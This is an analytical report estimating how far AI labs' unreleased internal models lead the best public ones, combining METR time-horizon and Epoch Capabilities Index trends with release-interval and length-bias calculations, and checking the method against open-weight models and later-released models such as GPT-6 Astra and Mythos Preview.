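A two-hour "time horizon" refers to tasks that take people two hours. The model is typically several times faster on the tasks it completes. Its chance of success is about even across tasks of that length, but varies from task to task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. An experienced employee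 who knows the code would often need less time.

The seven-month doubling time mentioned earlier dates from March 2025, when METR introduced the measure, and covers the period from 2019. Growth is now nearly twice as fast. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

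At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(1/3.6), or 1.2, in one month, 1.8 in three months and 3.2 in six. If the best public model can finish ten-hour tasks half the time, a three-month lag implies an internal model that can do the same with 18-hour tasks. At the old seven-month doubling time, it would be 13.5-hour tasks. Three months of progress at the new rate equals about six months at the old one.

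### Why one measurement is much shakier than the trend

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. That gap is 3.6 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at the current rate, whereas a three-month lag is worth less than one doubling.

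If OpenAI or Anthropic had a model three months ahead of Opus 4.6, its horizon would have been about 21 hours, well within the uncertainty range for Opus 4.6. METR could have tested both models and still been unable to tell from the horizons alone which was better. METR also warned that its task suite at the time gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, so its measurement of the better model would have been unreliable.

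The ECI is more precise. The slight overlap between the 90% intervals for GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro suggests that each interval is a little wider than 3.5 points, or roughly three months of progress, compared with 13 months for the METR measurement. Only a small part of this difference arises because the ECI's 90% intervals are narrower than 95% intervals like METR's would be.

METR's interval was so wide because the suite had too few hard tasks. Only 19 were estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Many of the long tasks also had guessed human times instead of measured ones. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the suite's 228 tasks as lacking a valid human measurement.

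With so little data at the top, small choices in the analysis can affect the estimates. METR (2026) found that a mistake in its curve fitting had inflated some recent models' horizons, and fixing it cut them by up to 20%. A 20% cut equals a little over a month of progress, which is as large as the whole gap between public and internal models if the release lag is at the short end of its range.

Longer tasks would help, but Cotra, who works at METR, doubts they can completely solve the problem. A month-long software project divides fairly well into smaller jobs, unlike a single bug fix, which several people can't usefully share. A model that reliably handles two-week tasks might therefore complete much longer projects by giving pieces to copies of itself. If so, it isn't clear what a horizon of several months would measure.

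The trend is much less uncertain than the individual horizons, because an error in one horizon has little effect on the slope of a line that spans years. Nguyen and Fithian put the horizon of GPT-4, released in March 2023, at 4 minutes. Growth from there to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is 7.5 doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. If the horizon of Opus 4.6 is 5.3 hours instead, the doubling time is 5.5 months, and if it is 66 hours, the doubling time is 3.5 months. A factor of 12 uncertainty in the horizon therefore produces a factor of 1.6 uncertainty in the doubling time, and a fit to many models would narrow it further.

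*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on 29 November, tested this more thoroughly on METR's data. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, although it often comes from only a few people and ignores everyone who failed. The reanalysis carried that uncertainty through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

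The horizons changed much more. Treating the human times as uncertain widened their confidence intervals by 14%, and counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or more than four months of progress.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor does not change the ratio between the public and internal models' horizons. Suppose the best public model has a measured horizon of 20 hours. A three-month lead would put the best internal model at about 36 hours. If METR's human times are all too long by a factor of 2.3, the true figures are about 9 and 15 hours, and if they are too short by that factor, the figures are 46 and 82. The internal model's horizon is 1.8 times as long in each case. Estimates of the gap should therefore be given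 as a ratio, because converting the ratio into hours adds all the uncertainty about the horizons' absolute length.

A 10% error in the doubling time barely changes the ratio. If the doubling time were 3.2 or 4.0 months instead of 3.6, three months would be worth a factor of 1.9 or 1.7.

ErnestScribbler points out that stronger professionals may have worked on the harder tasks, which outsiders can't test without more data from METR. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short relative to those for short tasks, and METR has underestimated the newest models the most. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the measured one, and the hidden gap between public and internal models would be larger.

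### How the fitting window changes the rate

A 10% error is small compared with the effect of choosing which years to include. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. The same three-month lag corresponds to a factor of 1.35 at the first rate, 1.41 at the second, 1.60 at the third and 1.78 at the November 2026 rate.

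Extending a trend from too long a window can make a forecast too low, as Cotra's forecasts show. In January 2026 she extended the 2019–2025 trend and got a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours for the end of the year. She raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. By early March, after seeing the estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecast was much too low and guessed that the horizon would be above 100 hours by the end of the year.

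Epoch AI studied the acceleration more systematically in April 2026. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The simplest curve was a single straight line, meaning a constant rate. Another used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The rest bent upwards by different amounts or allowed a break in the trend. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date.

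Any curve that is flexible enough can fit past data, so Epoch AI judged the curves on results it had not used to fit them. It fitted each curve to the models released up to a cutoff date, predicted the later results and measured the errors, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Its main measure was the error over the six months after each cutoff.

This is the right test for estimating the gap between public and internal models because, if the release lag is constant, estimating today's internal frontier is the same task as forecasting the public frontier a few months ahead.

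The evidence for acceleration was strong on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The two separate lines predicted best overall, with the line for reasoning models rising two to three times as fast as the other, which agrees with the ECI rates of 14 and 6 points a year. But on each individual measure, several upward-bending curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise rate.

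The shape of the growth curve matters because the hidden gap depends on growth in the latest few months. Suppose the ECI frontier has risen by an average of 14 points a year since September 2024. If it rose in a straight line, it gained 3.5 points in the last three months. If the rate climbed steadily from 10 points a year to 18, it gained about 4.4. Both histories start and end at the same scores, and scatter between models can easily hide the difference between them.

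*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports a similar result for the time horizon. Four reasonable curves fit METR's data about equally well but give very different long-term forecasts. This is a serious problem for forecasting 2030, but a much smaller one for estimating the hidden gap, which requires a forecast of only a few months, while the curves are still fairly close together.

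More frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is, because each small advance appears sooner. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing a sloping line between record-setting releases, and its main conclusions held.

WeirdML V2 was the only one of the four measures that showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted it best. This may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and labs have not concentrated on training for such conditions. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change of pace reliably.

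The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so labs can train models by trial and error on a huge scale. Progress may have been slower in work that is harder to grade. A three-month lag could then mean that internal models are far ahead of public ones in software engineering but only modestly ahead in, for example, legal strategy, and neither the ECI nor the time horizon would show the difference.

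For a gap measured in months, the right rates to use are the recent ones, which are 14 points a year on the ECI and a doubling every 3.6 months on the time horizon. A longer window would reduce the noise but would also average in a slower period that has ended. Effective compute has no comparably recent estimate, so its figures deserve the least weight. The older, slower rates in the table show how much the answer depends on the choice of period. The rows for a single date describe the same progress in different ways, so it would be a mistake to add or multiply them together.

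| Scale and rate used | Growth rate | One-month lag | Three-month lag | Six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute, slow algorithmic progress | × 8.1 a year | × 1.19 | × 1.7 | × 2.9 |
| Effective compute, central estimate | × 12.7 a year | × 1.24 | × 1.9 | × 3.6 |
| Effective compute, fast algorithmic progress | × 24 a year | × 1.30 | × 2.2 | × 4.9 |
| ECI, non-reasoning models | + 6 points a year | + 0.5 | + 1.5 | + 3.0 |
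| ECI, frontier since September 2024 | + 14 points a year | + 1.2 | + 3.5 | + 7.0 |
| Time horizon, March 2025 estimate | Doubles every 7 months | × 1.10 | × 1.35 | × 1.8 |
| Time horizon, 2025 models up to August | Doubles every 4.4 months | × 1.17 | × 1.6 | × 2.6 |
| Time horizon, November 2026 estimate | Doubles every 3.6 months | × 1.21 | × 1.8 | × 3.2 |

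## How the gap changes between one release and the next

Claude Fable 5 took the top ECI score among public models on 9 June 2026, and no public model beat it for 84 days, until Claude Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. Epoch AI's trend line, extended past Fable 5, rises by 3.3 points over that period. If the labs' internal models kept to the trend, their lead over public models grew by 3.3 points even if no lab changed how long it holds models back. An estimate for a particular day therefore needs both the release lag and the time since the last release.

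*Staleness*, which combines the two, is how long ago the best internal model was as good as the best public model is now. If the best public model on 1 December is as good as the best internal model was on 1 September, staleness is three months.

### If internal progress is smooth

Let r be the trend rate, L the release lag and T the time between releases. Suppose the internal frontier rises a little every day. Every T months the lab sets aside its current best version, prepares it for L months and releases it.

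On release day, the public gets a model that is L months old, so staleness is L. Staleness then grows by one day per day, because the best public model stays the same until the next release. It reaches L + T just before that release, which brings it back down to L.

Engineers who study communication networks know this pattern well. The survey *Age of Information* (2020) describes how the age of a receiver's latest update falls to the delivery delay whenever an update arrives and then climbs until the next one. On a graph this makes a sawtooth, and the average age comes from the area under it. For AI releases, each tooth is a rectangle L high and T wide with a triangle on top that is T high and T wide. The area is LT + T²/2, and dividing by the width T gives an average staleness of L + T/2. Hence:

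average gap = r(L + T/2)

With a lag of 2 months, a release every 2.5 months and the recent growth rate of 1.17 ECI points a month, the gap is 2.3 points just after a release and 5.3 points just before the next, and it averages 3.8 points. Multiplying the rate by the lag alone gives 2.3 points, the smallest gap in this case.

### If internal progress comes in steps

A lab doesn't necessarily have something better in-house every day. Suppose instead that each new model arrives in one jump, worth the whole T months of progress, and that the lab has nothing stronger than its public model until then. If L is shorter than T, the lab releases each model before the next one arrives. The gap is then rT while the lab holds the new model and zero the rest of the time. The lab holds a model for L months out of every T, so:

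average gap = rT × L/T = rL

With the same numbers, the gap is 2.9 points for 80% of the time. It is zero for the other 20%, the two weeks or so between each release and the next internal model. The average is 2.3 points, exactly what the simple formula from the start of the report gives, although the gap is never that size.

Staleness is a poor guide to the gap in this case. The day before a new internal model arrives, the internal frontier is level with the public one, and the next day it is 2.9 points ahead. Multiplying staleness by the trend rate estimates the gap well only when progress is smooth.

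The two averages differ by rT/2, or 1.5 points, because the smooth version counts each day's progress immediately, while the stepwise version counts none until a model is ready. Real labs are somewhere in between, because staff may use snapshots of a model that is still in training. If these snapshots make the internal frontier rise in n equal steps for every public release, the average gap is r(L + T/2 − T/(2n)). This equals the stepwise average, rL, when n is 1, and approaches the smooth average as n grows. Three steps give 3.3 points, which is two-thirds of the way from the stepwise average to the smooth one.

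The gap also does not appear to drop to zero after a release. Delaney and Acharya noted that OpenAI still had not released its olympiad model when it launched GPT-5.

### How often the leading labs release

Not every release advances the public frontier, so a gap calculation should measure time from a new release only if it gives the public a better model. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of its new flagship on 26 June, and Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here* (2026) reported general access on 9 July, 77 days after GPT-5.5's release. But Epoch AI scored GPT-5.6 Sol at 161.06, slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro's 161.71. Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July, also scored below Fable 5. These differences are well within the margin of error, so either model might have been a small advance.

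The table therefore lists releases that raised a developer's best public ECI score. The last row does the same for the whole industry. Dates are in 2026 unless marked otherwise.

| Developer | Releases that raised its best score | Days between releases |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro (11 Dec 2025), GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 Pro (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 Pro (23 Apr), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 Nov) | 56, 28, 49, 133, 75 |
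| Anthropic | Opus 4.5 (24 Nov 2025), Opus 4.6 (5 Feb), Opus 4.7 (16 Apr), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), Opus 5.5 (by 23 Oct), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | 73, 70, 42, 12, 84, then 69 split between two intervals |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro (18 Nov 2025), Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 Feb), Gemini 3.7 Flash (13 Aug), Gemini 4 Argon (by 23 Oct) | 93, 175, at most 71 |
| Whole industry | GPT-5.2 Pro (11 Dec 2025), GPT-5.3 Codex (5 Feb), GPT-5.4 Pro (5 Mar), GPT-5.5 Pro (23 Apr), Fable 5 (9 Jun), Fable 5.1 (1 Sep), GPT-6 Astra (3 Sep), Fable 5.2 (9 Nov) | 56, 28, 49, 47, 84, 2, 67 |

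The dates up to August come from Epoch AI's data. The later ones come from Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Axios (for GPT-6 Astra), and Riley's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (2026). Astra's date is that of its limited launch, so the two-day interval is somewhat longer for ordinary subscribers.

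Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon can be dated only to 23 October or earlier, because that is when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Argon had tied Fable 5.1 and that Opus 5.5 shared the top spot with GPT-6 Astra. The last row omits Opus 5.5 because a tie doesn't raise the record. It also omits GPT-6.2 Astra because Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, places it and Fable 5.2 at the top of the index without ranking one above the other.

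On average, Anthropic raised its own best score every 50 days and OpenAI every 68. Google took up to 113 days. The industry record rose every 48 days.

Epoch AI fits its trend line to the scores of record-setting models at release. Between releases, the line keeps rising while the best public score stays flat, so the public frontier usually falls behind it. On 31 August the line stood at 165.2, but the best public model was still Fable 5, at 162.5. The trend line is useful for measuring the speed of progress. To show what the public can use on a given day, Epoch AI also prepares a "daily max" series, which carries the best score forward unchanged until a better model appears.

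### Several labs at once

Each frontier is the level of the best model from any developer, and competition affects the two frontiers differently. On the public side, it shortens the wait for a better model. If two equally strong labs each release every 2.5 months and take turns, the public gets a better model every 1.25 months, and the average gap in the smooth case falls from 3.8 points to 3.1. With three labs it falls to 2.8. More labs can't bring it below 2.3 points, because every new model is already two months old when it comes out.

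Real labs differ in strength and do not take turns releasing models. After 11 December 2025, the three labs in the table made 15 releases that raised their own best scores, but only seven or eight of these clearly raised the industry's best score, so the industry record rose hardly more often than Anthropic's own. Competition did more to shorten the longest waits. OpenAI went 133 days without raising its best score and Google went 175, but the public never waited more than 84 days for a new industry record.

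A rival's model also limits the drop in public capability when a lab withdraws its best model. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, the best remaining public model was GPT-5.5 Pro, only 0.8 points lower. If Anthropic had been the only leading lab, the best remaining model would have been Opus 4.8, almost five points below Fable 5. The hidden gap can therefore widen when a model is withdrawn, even if the labs make no progress internally.

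The leading public model may also differ from field to field. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 a 164. Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics version of the index, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, three points below Fable 5.1. Someone tracking mathematical ability should therefore have started counting again from Astra's release, while someone tracking software engineering should have kept counting from Fable 5.1's release two days earlier.

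Measuring the internal side by the best model at any lab makes the gap larger. Suppose the best public model scores 165, two labs have unreleased models at 166, and a third lab has one at 171. The gap is 6 points. If the first two labs release their models, the gap falls only to 5. It stays there until the third lab releases its model or someone else releases one that scores above 166. An average of all the labs' release lags would not show this, because the gap depends on the lag of whichever lab is ahead.

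A zero gap is also less likely when several labs are counted together. The stepwise formula assumes that L is shorter than T, but industry records come every 1.6 months and a realistic lag is 2 months. At that pace, some lab already has the next record-setting model before the previous one is released. The gap then alternates between one step of 1.8 points and two steps totalling 3.7, and never closes. Its average is still rL, or 2.3 points, because an average of 1.3 record-setting models (L/T) are awaiting release at any time.

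### Why a random day tends to fall in a long wait

The calculations so far assume that releases are evenly spaced. When the waits between releases vary, their plain average understates the length of the wait in progress on a typical day.

*Size bias, sampling, the waiting time paradox, and infinite divisibility* (2010) explains the reason with a dart thrown at a line divided into intervals. The dart is twice as likely to land in an interval of length two as in one of length one. In the same way, a randomly chosen day is more likely to fall in a long wait than a short one. Statisticians call this *length bias*.

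Suppose labs keep four successive models hidden for 1, 1, 1 and 9 months, with no overlap. The plain average is 3 months. But nine of the twelve hidden months belong to the last model, so someone who looks at a random hidden moment has a 75% chance of finding that one. The average length of the period found is:

(1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 9 × 9) / 12 = 84/12 = 7 months

The average time between releases, weighting each period by its length, is the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths. It equals the plain average only when all the periods are equally long.

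The random moment falls, on average, halfway through the hidden period, so the lab has already held the model for an average of 3.5 months. That is longer than the average complete period of 3 months. If the internal frontier rises smoothly during each hidden period and starts level with the public one, the average gap at a hidden moment is 4.1 points. Halving the 3-month average would give only 1.5 months and 1.8 points.

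*The inspection paradox in stochastic resetting* (2021) describes the same effect at a bus stop. If buses come at regular intervals, a passenger who arrives at a random time waits half an interval on average. If the intervals follow an exponential distribution with the same average, the average wait doubles to a full average interval. If the intervals vary even more, the average wait is longer than the average interval.

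Length bias is separate from the bias from leaving unreleased models out of the data. It would remain even if every lab published a complete list of its models and their dates.

The effect is modest for the industry records of 2026. The 84-day wait after Fable 5 was one of seven intervals but took up a quarter of the days. The intervals average 48 days, but the interval containing a randomly chosen day averages 60. The average time since the last record is therefore 30 days rather than 24, which adds about 0.2 points to the gap.

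Release lags range from perhaps a few weeks to ten months for o1, and they vary much more than the intervals between releases. The best internal model on a random day is therefore more likely to have a long lag than a model picked at random from past releases.

### What to assume on a given day

Outsiders don't know when the next release will come, but they do know when the last one was. If internal progress is roughly smooth, they can estimate the gap for any date:

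hidden gap today = r × (L + time since the last public record)

On 31 August, 83 days after Fable 5 came out, the gap would have been about 5.5 points, assuming a two-month lag. The usual range is lower if records are spaced evenly at the industry's average interval. The following figures are in ECI points and assume the same lag.

| Day | Smooth internal progress | Internal progress in steps |
|---|---|---|
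| Day after a record-setting release | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Average day | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Day before the next one | 4.2 | 3.7 |

An observer should assume a gap of about two points even on the day after a major release. People are most likely to compare public and internal models at a launch, which is also when the gap is smallest. By the day before a public model sets the next record, the gap has probably grown to about four points. If the wait is unusually long, the estimate should keep rising by about 1.2 points a month.

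A release that barely raises the record should not fully reset the staleness count. In October 2025, two months after GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro raised the top score by only 0.3 points and left the public frontier about two points below Epoch AI's trend line. Counting from GPT-5 Pro would have reset staleness to the release lag alone, even though the best public score had barely risen. In such cases it is safer to keep counting from the earlier model until a release brings the public frontier roughly back to the trend.

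## Checking the method where both the lag and the gap are known

Nobody outside the labs can check today's hidden gap, but the same calculation applies to any two frontiers where one trails the other. If outsiders know both the delay and the difference in capability, they can multiply the delay by the trend rate and see whether the result matches the difference. They can do this for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the closed models they trail, which run only on the developer's servers, because outsiders can test both. They can also use models that were once hidden and now have scores.

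### Open-weight and closed models

Epoch AI measured the lag and the gap for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. The gap is the best ECI score of any public model minus the best score of an open-weight one. It averaged 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the record holder at the time was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days since that date. To judge significance, Epoch AI drew many random samples from its benchmark scores and refitted the whole index to each one. An open model counts as having caught up with an earlier record holder if it scores higher in at least 5% of the refitted versions. The average lag by this definition was four months.

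At 14 points a year, four months are worth 4.7 points, far short of the measured 8.

Most of the shortfall comes from the 5% rule. An open model that scores below an old record holder in 19 refits out of 20 still counts as matching it, which shortens the lag. The 8-point difference is the full gap between the two scores, with no such allowance. When Epoch AI required the open model to score strictly higher, the average lag rose to six months. That converts to 7 points, at the lower bound of the measured interval.

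The lag can depend heavily on the rule for deciding when two models count as level. On 28 May 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, with a score of 151.0. The first closed model to beat that score was Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.1 on 18 November 2025, so the strict lag was 191 days, or 6.3 months. If Kimi K2.6 counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro and with the next record holder, GPT-5.2 Pro, the lag starts on 5 February and falls to 3.7 months. The score gap to the best closed model is the same under both rules. Because the frontier rises in steps, a tolerance of a few points can shorten the lag by one or two whole intervals between releases.

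Epoch AI has refitted the index since May. With the scores it published in September, the average difference over the same 148 days is a little over 9 points, and the strict lag is about seven months. The formula converts seven months to about 8 points, which is again roughly a point too low.

Epoch AI's earlier figures seem to fit the method less well. In October 2025, it put the average lag since January 2023 at about three months (more exactly, 3.5) and the average difference at 7 points. The method converts that lag to 4.1 points at the reasoning-era rate and only 1.8 at the slower rate that held for most of the period. The test is weak, though, because the 90% interval for the difference ran from 0 to 14 points. The test also used the lenient definition of catching up, under which DeepSeek-V2 counted as having matched GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored a point lower.

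Jumps in capability add to the mismatch. In the summer of 2024, Epoch AI rated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B on par with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 12 September, OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models. The difference rose to nearly 8 points that day, while the lag was still zero. DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-mini 130 days later. Over that period, the lag averaged about two months. The trend rate converts that lag to only 2.5 points because it leaves out the jump, whereas the actual difference averaged about 8.

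The method overestimates the gap when progress has been slow. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 in May 2024, a lag of 14 months, which at 6 points a year implied a gap of 7 points. The actual gap to the best closed model was about 3 points, because closed models had hardly improved on GPT-4 in the meantime.

Anyone converting a release lag into a capability gap should therefore use the strict definition, under which the lag lasts until a public model scores at least as high as the hidden one did.

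### Private and public benchmarks

The lag also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. It is measured as the time between the first closed model crossing a score threshold and the first open-weight model crossing the same one, with thresholds usually set every five percentage points. In results from 17 benchmarks, with about 110 data points in all, the recent lag is 4 to 6 months on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on the eight with private questions.

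At the ECI trend rate, the public benchmarks imply a difference of 4.7 to 7 points and the private ones 9.3 to 11.7. Epoch AI's figure of 8 points falls between the two ranges, as expected for an index that mixes both kinds of test.

The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models train harder for the public tests, or let some of the questions get into their training data. Epoch AI considers the first plausible and warns that its figures may therefore understate the true difference. But part of the longer lag on private benchmarks may come from flaws in the testing. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there can lower the scores. Some private benchmarks are also not entirely private. For example, OpenAI had access to FrontierMath material, which could have helped closed models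 reach the thresholds early.

This bias should be smaller for the hidden gap, because the same few labs build both the internal and the public models and presumably prepare them for tests in similar ways. It could return if the best internal model and the best public one came from labs that prepare their models differently.

A private test is still the safer choice where one exists, but the best-known private measure of general autonomy, METR's time horizon, is also the noisiest. The lag and the growth rate should come from the same scale. Multiplying a ten-month lag from private tests by a growth rate from mostly public ones would give a number that doesn't measure the gap on either kind of test.

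### Models that were once hidden

We can test predictions of the hidden gap using a model that has since been released. We find the best public model on the day the lab first used the hidden one, predict the gap between them, and compare the prediction with the difference in their scores.

The prediction uses the formula from the previous section, in which the gap is the trend rate times the sum of the release lag and the time since the last public record. That sum is the time from the last public record before first use to the hidden model's release, so the exact day of first use doesn't matter as long as it falls after that record. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra by 7 August 2026 at the latest. If its staff first used the model any time after Fable 5 came out on 9 June, the relevant period is the 86 days from that date to Astra's launch, and the predicted gap is 3.3 points.

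Four models have usable dates. For GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, the date of the first known outside tests stands in for the date of first internal use. The GPT-5.5 row assumes that OpenAI had the Pro version by the date of those tests.

| Hidden model | Best public model at the time | Days from its release to the hidden model's | Predicted gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | o3-pro (147.5) | 58 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
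| GPT-5.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6) | 49 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, scored as Fable 5 | GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2) | 124 | 4.8 | 6.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 (162.5) | 86 | 3.3 | 3.5 |

The table omits Claude Fable 5.1 and its November successor, Fable 5.2, because Anthropic hasn't published a first-use date for either, so the right public model to compare each with is unknown. Astra's measured gap uses Lee's reported overall score of 166, which may come from a slightly different fit of the index than Fable 5's score.

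The predictions are too low in all four cases, by 0.2 to 1.5 points. This could be chance with so few models, but selection probably contributes. Labs and outside testers document dates mainly for models they consider important, and those tend to be the ones that improved most.

The table is also an easier test than it looks. The measured scores belong to the finished models, whereas staff first used earlier and presumably weaker versions. Every score is also public, so the comparison mostly checks whether the public frontier kept to its trend between two releases. The Mythos row uses Claude Fable 5's score in place of Mythos Preview's. That score is probably slightly too high, since Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model.

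### Scores for the hidden model itself

Mythos Preview is a rare case where some scores come from the internal model itself. Anthropic rated it on a private version of the ECI, which combines Epoch AI's data with hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. These scores are not comparable with the public index, but they can be used to compare Anthropic's models with each other.

On Anthropic's chart, Claude Opus 4.6 scores about 153 and Mythos Preview about 161. The earlier trend was about 15.6 points a year. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, 124 days before Fable 5, so the formula predicts a gap of 5.3 points. The measured gap is about 8 points, or about half a year of progress at that rate.

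Even that figure is uncertain, with large error bars, because Anthropic had few benchmarks hard enough for the new model. To measure the change of pace, Anthropic fitted two straight lines to its best models and divided the later slope by the earlier one. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The 67.4-point slope would imply a gain of about 11 points in the 61 days from Opus 4.6 to the announcement of Mythos Preview. So the formula's 5.3 points are between half and two-thirds of the measured gap.

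The gap was larger still in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). If the best public models were on the trend when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it led them by about seven months of progress. That is twice the 3.5 months the formula gives from the model's full lag, though 3.5 months is still within the interval, near the bottom.

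These figures are for the version that Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. An earlier checkpoint scored very close to GPT-5.5 on the same benchmarks. Judging by the two models' distances from the trend, the April version was ahead of the earlier one by about three and a half months of normal progress, although Anthropic had first given staff an early version only six weeks before. So the date a model was first used and its final score can describe quite different versions, even if they share a name.

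The same problem affects METR's result. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview and estimated its time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The highest estimate for a public model was about 12 hours, for Opus 4.6. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2.2 over the 124-day lag, so the formula predicts about 26 hours.

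The prediction is well inside the interval, but the interval also includes 12 hours, which would mean no gap, and values that would mean a gap of more than four times. METR issued its warning about horizons above 16 hours on 8 May, when it published this result. Only five of the 228 tasks take people that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A direct comparison of two models is a little more precise than their separate intervals suggest, because models tend to fail the same tasks. Even so, METR (2026) warned in January against caring whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

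Other analysts tried to infer the time horizon from benchmark scores. In *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, Donahue (2026) fitted a line through the capability scores and time horizons of 14 reasoning models. The line fitted past models almost perfectly and gave about 16 hours for Mythos Preview. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* used Anthropic's private index and gave 40.3 hours for the same model. Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of 12 hours, so the first estimate implies about six weeks of progress and the second more than six months. METR's measurement doesn't show which is more accurate, because both forecasts are for the April version and METR tested the early one.

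### Why a single model can lie far from the trend

In Epoch AI's data, the 13 public models that set records between September 2024 and June 2026 are close to the line, on average 0.9 points away, or about three weeks of progress. o1 was the furthest above it, by 1.7 points, and GPT-5 Pro was the furthest below, by 2.2. Mythos Preview appears to have been further from the line than any of them, and people disagreed about why.

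The most popular explanation was model size. In the comments on *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one commenter calculated from a coding benchmark that the time horizon had grown 5.7-fold in 61 days. That would be a doubling every 24 days, compared with METR's estimate at the time of every 4.3 months. The commenter admitted that the benchmark was close to its ceiling, where converting scores to time horizons can give almost any answer. Another replied that a sudden increase in model size and pretraining compute should produce a result above the trend.

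*Claude Mythos #3*, a commentary on the release, similarly argues that, after accounting for its size and the time that had passed, Mythos did not break the trend, but that the renewed ability to build larger models was effectively a break in itself.

Anthropic gave a somewhat different account. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research and ruled out significant help from AI models. It did not describe the advance, because the details were sensitive, so outsiders can't tell how much of the jump came from size rather than new methods. Anthropic also said it did not know whether the faster pace would continue.

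If Mythos was a one-off jump, the formula's estimates were too low for a few months and then became accurate again. If it started a steeper trend, every later estimate that uses the old growth rate is too low as well.

The evidence up to September favours a one-off jump. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was back on the company's earlier trend, but this is weak evidence because Opus models belong to a smaller class than Mythos. The public frontier is more informative. Mythos Preview had been far ahead of the trend inside the lab, but when Fable 5 brought a model of its class to the public in June, it scored only half a point above Epoch AI's line. Fable 5.1 and Astra, released in September, scored about a point below the line and a point above it, respectively.

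GPT-4 had followed the same pattern on a larger scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eight times as much compute to train it as to train GPT-3.5. When OpenAI's staff first had GPT-4, in 2022, the best public models were from the GPT-3.5 series. The oldest version in that series with an ECI score dates from June 2023, and GPT-4 scores 13 points higher. At a rate of 6 points a year, even the full year between the first GPT-3.5 model and GPT-4 would have predicted a gap of only 6 points. The 13-point figure is a rough estimate of the actual gap because the June 2023 version may differ from the 2022 models, but no plausible correction would eliminate the 7-point difference.

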